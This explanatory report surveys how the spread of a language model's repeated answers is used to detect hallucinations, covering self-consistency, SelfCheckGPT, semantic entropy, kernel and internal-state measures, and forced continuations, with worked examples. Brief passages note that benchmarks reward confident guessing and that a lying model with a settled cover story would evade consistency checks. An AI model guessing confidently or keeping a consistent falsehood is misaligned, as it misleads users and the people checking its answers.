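# Using the spread of a language model's alternative answers to tell knowledge from guessing

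## What is the difference between knowing, guessing and lying in a language model?

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next, and it can give different answers to the same question. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) gives a medical example. Given identical instructions each time, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes correctly answers KRAS G12C and sometimes incorrectly answers KRAS G12D. These are two mutant forms of the same protein.

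Several methods use this variation. Self-consistency has the model work through a problem several times and takes the most common final answer. Semantic entropy measures how much a set of answers varies in meaning. Both treat agreement as a sign of knowledge and disagreement as a sign that the model is making something up. Whether that inference holds depends on what it means for a model to know something, and on how many other ways it can produce a false answer.

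### How one prompt gives several answers

A model works in tokens, word-pieces that are often three or four characters long. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and everything it has written so far. The program draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats. The resulting continuation of the prompt is called a sample. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each conditional on the prompt and the tokens before it.

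Suppose a model has written "KRAS G12" and now gives "C" a probability of 0.6 and "D" a probability of 0.4 (the numbers are invented). About six samples in ten will give "C", the right answer. A setting called temperature changes those odds. The program raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to one. At a temperature of 1, the odds stay at 60 to 40. At 0.1, "C" comes up about 98 times in 100, and at 2 only about 55 times. So a low temperature can make a model's answers agree even when its probabilities are divided. Farquhar and colleagues drew ten samples at temperature 1 to measure the spread, or how much the answers differ in meaning, and one at 0.1 to stand for the model's best answer.

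Users of some recent models can still repeat a question to get alternative answers, but they can't adjust the randomness. Anthropic tells developers to omit the temperature setting for Claude Fable 5.2, and AWS's *Claude Fable 5* lists 1.0 as the only value that the earlier model accepts. These models also reason before they answer, and nobody can switch that off, so two samples may diverge long before the word on which their answers differ.

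The hope that scatter would be informative comes from how training works. A base model, which has only learned to predict text, does best in training when its probabilities match the patterns in that text. One continuation ends up with most of the probability if the text repeats a fact a thousand times, but nothing favours one plausible answer over another if the text never mentions it. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, to be given only if known. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the true date is in autumn. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, a blog post by OATML, the Oxford group behind the sotorasib example, describes it as "plausible" that a model which invents something new each time is uncertain of the answer.

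The wording of a single answer does little to show a reader whether the model knew or guessed. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) asked five open-weight models 142 factual questions, once in full and once with the key name removed, so that a question about Geronimo's tribe became "Of which tribe was this chief?" Across both versions, 75.3% of the wrong answers contained no hedge such as "I think" or "might". The models made more errors when the name was removed, but they did not clearly hedge their wrong answers more often (27.3%, against 22.3% for the full questions).

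### Three senses of "the model knows"

In everyday use, someone who knows a fact can produce it on demand, however the question is asked. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested language models for this ability. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and wrote four questions about each, two in one direction (such as "Which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club?") and two in reverse. They drew eight samples per question at temperature 1 and counted a fact as known only if more than half of the gradable answers were right on all four questions, a standard referred to here as reliable answering. Five right answers out of eight on each question are enough, so the 60/40 model above could pass and still get the drug's target wrong four times in ten.

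A model may also know an answer in the sense of recognising it, without ever giving it. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) defines knowledge of a fact as the share of pairs, each made of one right and one wrong answer, in which the right answer scores higher. The score can come from the model's output probabilities or from a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity. The researchers tested three small open models on about 1,700 questions and drew 1,000 answers to each. On 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the true answer above every wrong one, although the model had not produced it once and the researchers had to add it to the list by hand. The probe had learned from other questions, so it could not simply have memorised these answers.

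Philosophers usually also require good grounds for knowledge. In *Defining Knowledge*, Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024) applied five philosophical definitions of knowledge to language models, and several of them exclude lucky guesses, for different reasons. On Robert Nozick's account, as they present it, a guess is not knowledge because nothing justifies it. For Crispin Sartwell, a guess is not even a belief, because a belief has to fit with the other things one believes. It is unsettled what would count as grounds for a model, but the candidates the paper mentions include a chain of reasoning, a citation, and a trace back to the training text.

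The sampling methods measure stability, which is only one part of reliable answering. They have no answer key, so they can only infer correctness, and a model can give the same answer every time without any grounds for it. In their standard form, they also repeat a single wording and vary only the random draw, which is a weaker test than the four questions that Calderon and colleagues asked. A model that always answers "Oasis" when asked who played the Boardwalk may fail when asked where Oasis first played, and resampling the original question will not reveal that. The methods also cannot test whether a model would recognize the right answer, at least when that answer never appears among the samples.

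### Guesses, lucky and otherwise

A guess is an answer that a model gives without grounds for preferring it to the alternatives. Usually, another sample could easily have produced an incompatible answer. The 60/40 model makes a lucky guess when it answers G12C and confabulates when it answers G12D. Farquhar and colleagues use "confabulation" only for answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, in the sense that they depend on irrelevant details such as the random seed. G12C and G12D come from the same probabilities and have the same spread. A spread score is therefore a property of the question, and it cannot separate lucky guesses from unlucky ones. Anyone who discards every answer to the sotorasib question loses six right answers for every four wrong ones.

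*What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) uses "confabulation" in nearly the opposite sense to the 2024 paper, although Yarin Gal co-wrote both. In the 2026 paper, a confabulation is a confident answer that stays wrong under every rewording and every sampling setting. An error that some rewording or resampling corrects is a "semantic illusion". The invented birthdays could be confabulations under both definitions, but the sotorasib answer is a confabulation under the 2024 definition and a semantic illusion under the 2026 one. This report uses the 2024 definition.

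Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, argue that many "hallucinations", the field's loose name for plausible falsehoods, are guesses that testing rewards. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or an "I don't know". Under that rule, a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than declining to answer, and developers choose between models partly on such scores. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* compares two models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The model o4-mini declined to answer 1% of the time, and was right on 24% of questions and wrong on 75%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini declined 52% of the time, and was right on 22% and wrong on 26%. On accuracy alone o4-mini is ahead, but if each error loses a point, it scores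 −51 per 100 questions and gpt-5-thinking-mini scores −4.

The same 2026 paper reports an early test of agreement as a remedy. Each of four models answered every SimpleQA question twice, and the answer was withheld if the model judged its two responses inconsistent. For GPT-5, right answers fell from 49% of questions to 42%, while wrong answers, inferred from the penalised scores, fell from about 44% to about 14%. Disagreement between responses therefore helps to identify wrong answers. The lost right answers probably include some lucky guesses, though faulty judgements of consistency would also remove right answers.

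The 14% that survived are harder to interpret. Two samples are very few, and the 60/40 model gives the same answer twice 52% of the time, including 16% of the time when both answers are wrong. Some of the surviving errors are probably guesses that happened to match. Others may be errors that repeated sampling would never reveal.

### Four sources of a false answer

Farquhar and colleagues separate confabulation from three other ways of being wrong, because they think that different mechanisms lie behind similar symptoms.

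Confabulation comes from ignorance, as with the birthdays. Either training never supplied the fact, or the model has stored it but cannot recall it. The second problem is more common in the strongest models, at least with facts from Wikipedia. Calderon and colleagues found that GPT-5 and Gemini 3 could reproduce 95–98% of the facts when given the surrounding passage, yet failed to recall 25–33% of them without reasoning first. There is less reason to expect scattered answers when the model has stored a fact but cannot recall it, since the fact might still bias the answers in one direction.

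A learned misconception is a falsehood that the model picked up from its training text. If enough people have written the same falsehood, the model learns to repeat it in the same way it learns to repeat a truth, so its sampled answers should agree with each other.

In a systematic reasoning fault, the model uses a wrong method, though its facts may be right. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, and in ten trials it answered 2 or 3, when the correct answer is 1. The model receives the word in chunks (D, EEP, SEE, K) rather than as letters, which makes it harder to count them. A fault of this kind should make the model's answers agree, but this example shows that they can still vary within a narrow wrong range.

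A language model lies when it states something it holds to be false. A model can recognise a correct answer and still give a different one without lying. In the 9% of questions where the probe found an answer that 1,000 samples had missed, nothing suggests that the models were withholding it; they may have been unable to produce it. A confident guess overstates the model's case, but it isn't a lie, because the model doesn't hold the answer to be false. It is hard to establish what a model holds to be false, and even if we could, it isn't obvious how much spread to expect in a lying model's answers. A model with one settled cover story would repeat it, while one that made up a new falsehood each time would give scattered answers. OATML lists "deliberate" deception among the things that semantic entropy won't catch.

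| Source of the false answer | Example | Predicted spread across samples |
|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Three different birthdays for one person | High: answers vary |
| Learned misconception | A popular error repeated in the training text | Low: answers agree |
| Systematic reasoning fault | Miscounting the letters in a word | Low: answers agree, or stay in a narrow wrong range |
| Lie | A false statement made to gain a reward | No clear prediction |

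If these predictions are right, high spread is a reason to doubt an answer, but low spread is consistent with knowledge, misconception, faulty reasoning and some lies.

### Scoring the methods: AUROC and calibration

Two measures assess different aspects of how well such a signal works. One is AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a score ranks a random wrong answer as more suspect than a random right one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. For example, suppose two wrong answers have spread scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and three right answers have scores of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The wrong answer has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs of one wrong and one right answer, all except 0.4 against 0.6, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Sadi and colleagues found that hedging words predicted error with an AUROC of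 0.56, barely better than chance.

Calibration is the match between how confident a model is and how often it is right. Weather forecasts are well calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days given a 70% chance of rain. Suppose that on each of 100 questions, eight out of ten sampled answers agree, and we treat this as 80% confidence. The model is well calibrated if about 80 of the majority answers are right, and overconfident by 20 points if only 60 are.

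A confidence score can do well on calibration and badly on AUROC, or the reverse. A model that is right 70% of the time and reports 70% confidence on every question is perfectly calibrated, but its AUROC is 0.5 because its confidence is the same for right and wrong answers. A model that reports 99% on every right answer and 98% on every wrong one has an AUROC of 1 but is badly calibrated. Ranking is enough for deciding which answers to check first. Calibration matters when someone has to decide whether an answer is safe to act on. It also bears on the question of grounds, since Fierro and colleagues mention a suggestion that a calibrated model's probability could itself be the justification that turns a belief into knowledge.

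Base models are often well calibrated, as expected from their training. Post-training, which uses examples and rewards to shape a base model into an assistant, can make calibration worse. Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's plots showing that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards.

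## How is disagreement among repeated answers measured?

A disagreement score summarizes several answers to the same question as a single number. To compute it, a person or a program has to decide which answers agree. This is easy for numbers, harder for sentences about a protein, and harder still for biographies that share some facts and differ in others. The methods differ mostly in how they make this decision.

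### Self-consistency: taking a vote

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, wanted to make models better at reasoning problems, and a measure of confidence came out of the work as a by-product. Their method has four steps:

1. Write a prompt with a few worked problems in it, so that the model sets out its reasoning and finishes with "The answer is" and a result. For arithmetic, the researchers wrote eight such examples.
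2. Sample many responses. They drew 40 per question, at a temperature of 0.5 or 0.7 depending on the model.
3. Extract the final answer from each response and discard the reasoning. For arithmetic, a short program takes the first number after "The answer is".
4. Return the most common final answer.

In symbols, if the final answers are a₁ to aₘ, the method returns the value of a that maximises Σ 1(aᵢ = a), where 1(…) is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise.

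In one problem, Henry makes two stops on a 60-mile bike trip, the first after 20 miles and the second 15 miles before the end, and the model must find the distance between them. When Google's PaLM-540B wrote the most probable token at each step, it subtracted 20 from 60 and answered 40. In one sampled answer, it subtracted both 20 and 15 from 60, and in another it placed the second stop at mile 45 and subtracted 20. Both samples gave the correct answer, 25.

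Wang and colleagues hypothesise that correct lines of reasoning, even when they differ, tend to reach the same answer, while faulty ones tend to reach different ones. If so, voting helps because it amplifies any lead the right answer has. In the sotorasib example, a single sample from the 60/40 model is wrong 40% of the time. With ten samples, the wrong answer wins the vote about 17% of the time, and with 40 samples about 7% (not counting ties). If a model favours the wrong answer, voting makes it wrong more often.

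The researchers also tried giving more weight to responses the model assigned a higher probability, but this made almost no difference. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, PaLM-540B got 74.4% right with equal votes and 74.1% with votes weighted by probability, adjusted for response length. The model had assigned nearly the same adjusted probability to all its responses, right or wrong, so the weights could hardly change the result.

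The vote share became a confidence score because of a further observation on GSM8K: the larger the share of responses that agreed with the winner, the more often the winner was right. Wang and colleagues suggested treating a low share as a sign that the model lacks confidence. Others took this up, and *Mirror-Consistency* (2024) describes the vote share as the most common way to get a confidence score from repeated samples. Its formula is

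Agree = (1/n) Σ 1(rᵢ = r̄),

where r₁ to rₙ are the sampled answers and r̄ is the winner. If 28 of 40 responses give the winning answer, the confidence is 0.7. A variant described in *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) asks the model to state its confidence in each sampled answer and weights the votes accordingly.

A vote share is on the same scale as a probability, so anyone with an answer key can check its calibration directly. OpenAI's researchers did this in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024), which introduced SimpleQA. They asked a model each question 100 times at temperature 1 and compared the frequency of the most common answer with how often that answer was right.

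Voting requires a way to tell when two answers are the same. Wang and colleagues acknowledged that their method works only if the final answer comes from a fixed set, such as numbers or the options in a multiple-choice test. They added that it could extend to open-ended text if someone found a good measure of whether two answers agree or contradict each other. *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023) drew ten samples, used a second language model to judge which differently worded answers were equivalent, and then counted votes.

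### SelfCheckGPT: testing each sentence against fresh samples

A vote gives one verdict on one answer, which is of little use for a biography in which the birthplace is right and the career is invented. Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023), in *SelfCheckGPT*, designed a method that scores each sentence separately. They also wanted it to work on systems such as ChatGPT, which at the time showed users its text but not its token probabilities. The procedure is as follows:

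1. Generate the response that needs checking. The researchers set the temperature to 0 for this.
2. Give the model the same prompt again and draw N more responses. They used 20, at temperature 1.
3. Compare each sentence of the original response with each of the new ones.
4. Average the results into a score for the sentence, from 0 (the samples support it) to 1 (they do not).

The researchers tried five versions of step 3. The simplest shows a language model the sentence and one of the samples, and asks whether the sample supports the sentence. "Yes" counts as 0, "no" as 1 and anything else as 0.5. The score of sentence i is then

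S(i) = (1/N) Σ xᵢⁿ,

where xᵢⁿ is the result for sentence i and sample n. Suppose the original biography has the sentence "She was born in Leeds", and the judge answers "yes" for 13 samples, "no" for six and something unclear for one. The score is (6 + 0.5)/20, or about 0.33. The judge has to be fairly capable. GPT-3's strongest version at the time answered "yes" or "no" 98% of the time, but a weaker version and the open model LLaMA could not do the task.

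Another version replaces the judge with an entailment classifier, a small model trained to decide whether one text follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The sentence's score is the average probability of contradiction, calculated without the "neither" option. A third version finds the most similar sentence in each sample, averages these similarities and subtracts the result from 1. A fourth uses one program to write multiple-choice questions about the sentence and another to answer them, once from the original response and once from each sample. The score is the share of answers that don't match. The last version builds a crude word-frequency model from the samples and gives a high score to sentences whose words are rare in it.

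The yes-or-no version has a weakness in long texts. A biography leaves out most of what is true about a person, yet a sample that doesn't mention a claimed birthplace gets the same "no" as one that gives a different birthplace. *Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations* (2024) sets out two formulas that treat these omissions differently. One divides the number of samples that support a claim by the number of all samples. The other divides it by the number that either support or contradict the claim. If eight samples out of 20 support the claim, two contradict it and ten don't mention it, the confidence is 0.4 by the first formula and 0.8 by the second. Neither formula can show whether a sample omits a fact because the model is unsure of it or only because the model wrote about something else.

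### Semantic entropy: grouping answers by meaning

Entropy measures how widely probability is spread over a set of outcomes. If the outcomes have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy is −Σ p ln p. For n outcomes, it ranges from 0, when one outcome is certain, to ln n, when all are equally likely. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

A language model assigns probabilities to strings of text, and entropy computed over those strings can greatly overstate disagreement when different strings give the same answer. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, illustrate this with the question "What is the capital of France?" Suppose a model answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "Rome" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. The entropy is 0.94. If the second answer is instead "It's Paris", the entropy over strings is still 0.94, although the two Paris answers now have a combined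 probability of 0.9. Counting them as one outcome reduces the entropy to 0.33.

Semantic entropy applies this correction automatically:

1. Sample several answers to the question, and record the probability of each if the model reveals it.
2. Sort the answers into groups with the same meaning.
3. Add up the probabilities within each group. If c is a group, the total is p(c).
4. Compute the entropy over the groups: SE = −Σ p(c) ln p(c).

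To decide whether two answers mean the same thing, the method checks whether each entails the other. "Sotorasib targets KRAS G12C" entails "Sotorasib targets a form of KRAS", but the vaguer sentence does not entail the more specific one, so the two answers go into different groups. The check has to include the question, because a one-word answer such as "Paris" entails nothing on its own.

The sorting program compares each answer in turn with the first member of every existing group. If the two entail each other, it adds the answer to that group, and if no group matches, it starts a new one. Kuhn and colleagues used DeBERTa, an entailment classifier, for these comparisons. They checked it against 300 generated answers labelled by hand and found that it classified equivalence correctly 92.7% of the time on one set of questions and 95.5% on another. For sentence-length answers, Farquhar and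 colleagues used GPT-3.5 instead, because it agreed well with human raters.

Adding up the raw probabilities would favor short answers, because each additional token lowers an answer's probability. If every token has a probability of 0.8, a three-token answer has a probability of 0.51 and a 15-token answer only 0.04, even if they mean the same thing. Farquhar and colleagues therefore use the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which is 0.8 for both answers, though they acknowledge that this has little theoretical justification. The adjusted probabilities of all the answers can add up to more than one, so the method rescales the group totals to sum to one before step 4.

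The formula in step 4 comes from the 2024 paper. In 2023, Kuhn and colleagues estimated the entropy with an unweighted average of −ln p(c) over the groups. Taken literally, that formula gives a model that is split 90/10 a score of 1.20 and a model that is split 50/50 a score of 0.69, so the more divided model looks more certain. The 2024 formula, which weights each group by its probability, gives 0.33 and 0.69. In their blog post, Farquhar and colleagues report that the change gave much better results. They also write that both estimators should have the same expected value, which is true if the unweighted average is taken over the sampled answers instead of the groups.

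Many companies do not reveal their models' token probabilities. The 2024 paper's discrete semantic entropy does not need them, because it sets p(c) to the share of sampled answers that fall into group c. With enough samples, these shares approach the model's actual probabilities. Farquhar and colleagues found that the discrete version worked about as well as the standard one. Wang and colleagues had similarly found that equal votes did as well as weighted ones.

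### A worked example

Suppose someone asks a model for the target of sotorasib ten times and gets ten differently worded answers. Each string has a share of one-tenth, so the entropy over strings is ln 10, or 2.30 nats, whatever the answers mean. The discrete semantic entropy depends on the meanings. If seven answers mean G12C and three mean G12D, it is

−(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.3 ln 0.3) = 0.25 + 0.36 = 0.61.

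| What the ten answers mean | Group shares | Entropy over strings | Discrete semantic entropy | Equivalent number of equally likely meanings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ten mean the same | 1 | 2.30 | 0 | 1 |
| Seven mean G12C, three mean G12D | 0.7, 0.3 | 2.30 | 0.61 | 1.8 |
| Five meanings, two answers each | 0.2 each | 2.30 | 1.61 | 5 |
| Ten different meanings | 0.1 each | 2.30 | 2.30 | 10 |

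The last column gives e raised to the power of the semantic entropy, which may be the easiest form of the score to interpret. If a model's answers split 70/30 between two meanings, their spread is about the same as if they were divided evenly among 1.8 meanings.

Unlike vote share, entropy depends on how the less common answers are split. If six out of ten answers agree, the vote share is 0.6 whatever the other four are, but the semantic entropy is 0.67 if those four agree with each other and 1.23 if each means something different. Entropy isn't a probability, so it has to be converted before it can be compared with accuracy. *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* converts it with a function that equals 1 when the entropy is zero and declines smoothly towards 0 as the entropy grows. Calculating AUROC doesn't require this conversion.

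Discrete semantic entropy also tends to be too low, as *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) points out, because a meaning that never comes up in the samples adds nothing to the score. The bias is slight for the 60/40 model, where the true entropy is 0.67 and batches of ten samples average 0.62. It is much larger for a model that is equally likely to name any day of the year as someone's birthday. The true entropy is then ln 365, or 5.90, but ten samples can't give more than ln 10, or 2.30.

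The 2025 paper corrects for this by estimating how many meanings the model could produce in all, including those the samples missed. *SENECA* (2026) instead estimates the total probability of the missed meanings. Someone who only wants to know which questions the model is least sure of may not need either correction, as long as every question gets the same number of samples. But the bias matters to anyone who sets a cut-off using 20 samples per question and then applies it to scores computed from five.

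### Extending semantic entropy to long texts

A paragraph makes many claims, so two paragraphs hardly ever entail each other. Farquhar and colleagues explain that regenerating each sentence several times and comparing the results also fails, because the model may write about a person's family in one sample and their profession in the next. The samples then differ in what they mention, even if the model would answer questions about either topic consistently.

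Their solution is to turn each claim back into a question:

1. Have a language model split the paragraph into separate factual claims.
2. For each claim, have a language model write questions to which the claim could be the answer. The researchers asked for three questions twice, making six.
3. Put each question to the original model three times, along with the text that came before the claim, and ask for an answer of as few words as possible.
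4. For each question, compute the discrete semantic entropy of the three new answers together with the original claim.
5. Average over the questions to get a score for the claim.

For the claim "She was born in Leeds", one of the questions might be "In which city was she born?" If the new answers are Leeds, Leeds and Bradford, then three of the four answers, counting the original, are Leeds, and the entropy is 0.56. The highest possible entropy for four answers is ln 4, or 1.39.

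The averaging in step 5 can hide the model's uncertainty. If the other five questions ask about something the model is sure of, such as the country of her birth, their entropies are all 0 and the claim's score drops to 0.09. Farquhar and colleagues identify question writing as the procedure's main source of errors, since some questions miss obvious aspects of the claim.

They made two adjustments for GPT-4, which wrote their test biographies. It often declined to answer, so they set the entropy to its maximum if more than half of the answers to a question contained a phrase such as "not available" or "unknown". They also loosened the rule for grouping answers, because DeBERTa, which they used for this task, tended to miss matches. Two answers counted as the same if at least one entailed the other and neither contradicted the other.

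SelfCheckGPT and this procedure can both score a single claim, but they collect different evidence. SelfCheckGPT lets the model write freely and then looks for the claim in those samples, many of which may have no bearing on it. Asking a direct question nearly always gets an answer about the claim, but it relies on a program to ask the right question. Later work has mostly continued to ask questions. *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild* (2025) uses generated questions to apply uncertainty scores designed for short answers to the claims in a long text, with five questions per claim in one setting. *IUQ* (Fan, Duan and Xu, 2026) also questions the model about its claims, and combines the agreement between samples with a measure of how faithful the model is to what it wrote within a single sample.

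Long mathematical solutions are also hard to group by meaning. Muhammed, Tuccari and colleagues (2026) observe in *SelfCheck-Eval* that two solutions can share almost all their reasoning but differ at the last step, while two that look very different can reach the same result. A program that groups whole solutions by meaning could easily put the first pair together and separate the second. Self-consistency avoids this by comparing only the final answers, but it therefore can't detect faulty reasoning behind a correct answer.

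### Degrees of similarity instead of groups

Semantic entropy groups answers by meaning, so it treats any two as either the same or different. Nikitin, Kossen and colleagues (2024) object in *Kernel Language Entropy* that this separates "apple" from "granny smith" as sharply as from "house". Nguyen, Payani and Mirzasoleiman (2025) add in *Beyond Semantic Entropy* that the method also ignores differences between answers within a group, and that both problems matter more as models write longer sentences.

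*Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (Li and Du, 2026) points out that strict grouping can also depend on the order in which the answers arrive. Suppose the classifier judges answer A equivalent to B, and B equivalent to C, but not A to C. If A arrives first, B joins it and C starts a new group, which gives an entropy of 0.64. If B arrives first, A and C both join it and the entropy is 0.

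Kernel language entropy replaces the groups with a table of similarities between every pair of answers. Mathematically the table is a matrix, K, scaled so that the entries on its diagonal add up to one. The score is

KLE = −Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ,

where the λᵢ are the eigenvalues of K. These are never negative and always add up to one, so the formula can treat them as probabilities. Each eigenvalue tells how much of the set of answers lies along one independent direction of meaning. If all the answers are alike, one eigenvalue is 1, the rest are 0, and the entropy is 0. If the answers have nothing in common, the eigenvalues are all equal and the entropy is as high as it can be.

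In the example of seven answers against three, suppose answers with the same meaning have a similarity of 1, and a G12C answer and a G12D answer have a similarity of s. If s is 0, the eigenvalues are 0.7 and 0.3 and the score is 0.61, exactly the discrete semantic entropy. If s is 0.5, the eigenvalues become 0.80 and 0.20 and the score falls to 0.49. At 0.9 it is 0.17, and at 1 it is 0. Nikitin and colleagues generalize the result for s = 0 by proving that, for any way of grouping the answers, some matrix K gives exactly the semantic entropy. Semantic entropy is therefore a special case of their method.

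Nikitin and colleagues get the similarities from an entailment classifier. It compares each pair of answers in both directions, each time giving 1 point for entailment, 0.5 for neutral and 0 for contradiction, so paraphrases get 2 points in total and contradictory answers get 0. These points become the strengths of the links in a network of answers. The researchers then compute a "heat kernel", e^(−tL), where the matrix L describes the links and t is a setting. Each answer is like a piece of metal, and each link is like a wire that conducts heat better the stronger the link is. The similarity of two answers depends on how much heat has travelled between them after a time t. At t = 0 no heat has moved, each answer resembles only itself, and ten answers score 2.30, the same as the entropy over strings. If t is very large, the heat has evened out among all the answers that are linked, even weakly,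 and these count as one. Nikitin and colleagues choose a value of t between these extremes.

Scoring similarity by degree helps when answers differ in ways that don't matter, but it can also hide real disagreement. In the sotorasib example, "KRAS G12C" and "KRAS G12D" differ by a single letter but cannot both be right. A similarity score based on topic or wording could put s close to 1, nearly removing the disagreement from the result. Li and Du point out that sentence embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the content of a sentence, can place two factually inconsistent statements close together. They multiply the embedding similarity by an entailment score, so that a pair must score high on both to count as similar. In kernel language entropy, two answers have no direct link if the classifier detects a contradiction between them, but some heat can still pass through a vaguer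 answer linked to both, such as "a mutant form of KRAS".

Another graded method takes its similarities from inside the model. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *INSIDE*, draw ten answers and record the model's internal activity at the last token of each one, in a middle layer of the network. This gives ten embeddings, which they compare in a ten-by-ten covariance matrix, Σ. Their EigenScore is

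E = (1/K) log det(Σ + αI) = (1/K) Σᵢ log λᵢ,

where K is the number of answers (not the similarity matrix above), α is a small constant of 0.001, I is the identity matrix, and the λᵢ are the eigenvalues of Σ + αI. The determinant, det, measures how large a volume the ten embeddings span. Embeddings that all point the same way span almost none. Nine of the ten eigenvalues then sit near the minimum of 0.001, each adding about −6.9 to the sum, and the score is very low. Answers with varied meanings spread the embeddings out and raise it.

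EigenScore does not need an entailment classifier or any definition of "the same meaning", but it requires access to the model's internal activity, which only the developer has if the model is closed. Its values are also hard to interpret, as are some scores computed from text alone. For instance, *Generating with Confidence* (2023) places the answers on a kind of map and scores each one by its distance from the centre. This singles out the odd answer among ten, but the paper describes the resulting confidence scores as hardly interpretable until someone calibrates them against known answers.

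*Position* (2026) treats these measures as forms of clustering, whether or not they sort the answers into explicit groups. Some mostly count the clusters, using eigenvalues to calculate an "effective number" of meanings that need not be a whole number. All of them depend on the sampled answers, so scores from different sampling settings are not comparable. Chen and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.5, half that used by Farquhar and colleagues, and allowed only the five most likely tokens at each step. At a temperature of 0.5, the 60/40 model gives G12C about 69% of the time and would look more certain on any of these measures.

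## What does forcing a different continuation add?

Suppose a model gives one answer with probability 0.95 and another with probability 0.05. Ten ordinary samples will all give the first answer about 60% of the time. It takes 59 samples to have a 95% chance of seeing the second answer at least once, and 299 if its probability is 0.01.

A cheaper way to look behind the usual answer is to make the model start differently. In a forced continuation, someone fixes a word, a sentence or a whole answer that the model did not choose, and the model writes the rest. The probability of an answer a is

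P(a) = Σ P(s) P(a | s),

where the sum runs over all possible beginnings s. Ordinary sampling estimates P(a) directly, but nearly all the samples go to the common beginnings. Forcing estimates P(a | s) for any chosen beginning, however rare. That figure can mislead on its own. *A Formal Framework for Uncertainty Analysis of Text Generation* (2026) points out that entropy computed after a fixed beginning covers only the answers that branch off from it. If a beginning has a probability of 0.05 and leads to G12D nine times in ten, it adds only 0.045 to the overall probability of that answer.

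### Branching on the first token

The first word of a response can settle whether a model works through a problem or answers at once. Wang and Zhou (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning without Prompting*, built a method on this, which they call chain-of-thought decoding:

1. Give the model a question in the bare form "Q: … A:", without asking it to reason.
2. Take the ten most probable first tokens.
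3. Continue from each one by writing the most probable token at every step, which gives ten responses.
4. Find the final answer in each response and calculate how clearly the model preferred it to the alternatives.
5. Return the answer with the clearest preference, or add up the scores of responses that agree and return the answer with the highest total.

The score in step 4 is the gap between the two most probable tokens, averaged over the n tokens of the answer:

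Δ = (1/n) Σ (p₁ − p₂).

In one problem, a glass costs $5, every second glass costs 60% of that, and Kylar wants 16 glasses. The most probable response from Google's PaLM-2 Large was just "$60.00", with a Δ of 0.029. Starting from the tenth most probable first token, the model worked through the problem and reached the right answer, $64, with a Δ of 0.994. Several of the other responses also gave 60, so a majority vote would have produced the wrong answer.

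Δ can also expose a lucky guess, which spread cannot. A model was asked whether Nicolas Cage was born in an even or an odd year, and one of its responses was "He was born in an even year". This is correct, but its Δ was 0.0, so the model gave "even" about the same probability as the runner-up. Another response began with the year, 1964, and gave the same answer with a Δ of 0.949.

The gains on GSM8K, the set of grade-school word problems, were large:

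| Model | Most probable response | Vote over ten samples | First-token branching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 9.9% right | 12.9% | 25.1% |
| PaLM-2 Large | 34.8% right | 40.6% | 63.2% |

Wang and Zhou explain that sampling helped so little because the models strongly tended to answer directly, so the first token hardly varied. Branching later often failed because the model rarely recovered once it had begun a response with a wrong number, although on the birth-year questions a branch in mid-sentence could still work.

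Much of the benefit came from getting the models to reason at all. When the prompt asked for reasoning, a vote over ordinary samples from PaLM-2 Large was right 85.3% of the time, compared with 87.0% for branching with added-up scores. Models that reason by default have less to gain this way. The score is also awkward to compute outside arithmetic. *GCoT-Decoding* (2026) reports that when the same phrase appears several times in a response, Δ can change noticeably depending on which occurrence counts as the answer. A free-form reply may have no obvious answer phrase.

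### Replacing the words that carry the meaning

First-token branching varies the opening of a response, whether or not the opening affects the meaning. Aichberger, Schweighofer and colleagues (2024), in *Semantically Diverse Language Generation for Uncertainty Estimation in Language Models*, instead look for the words on which the meaning depends. In "Albert Einstein proposed the theory of relativity", changing "proposed" to "introduced" makes no difference, but changing "Einstein" does. Their procedure is as follows:

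1. Have the model write an initial answer.
2. Compare the answer with itself using an entailment classifier, which naturally finds that it entails itself. Then calculate how each token would have to change to push the verdict towards "contradiction". Tokens with a large influence on the verdict get a high score.
3. Score every possible replacement in two ways: by how closely it matches the required change, and by the probability the model gives it at that point.
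4. Average the three scores and rank the replacements.
5. Insert the top-ranked replacement, delete everything after it, and let the model write a new ending. Repeat with the next replacement on the list.

The model's own probability is part of the ranking because a very unlikely word could make the rest of the answer incoherent.

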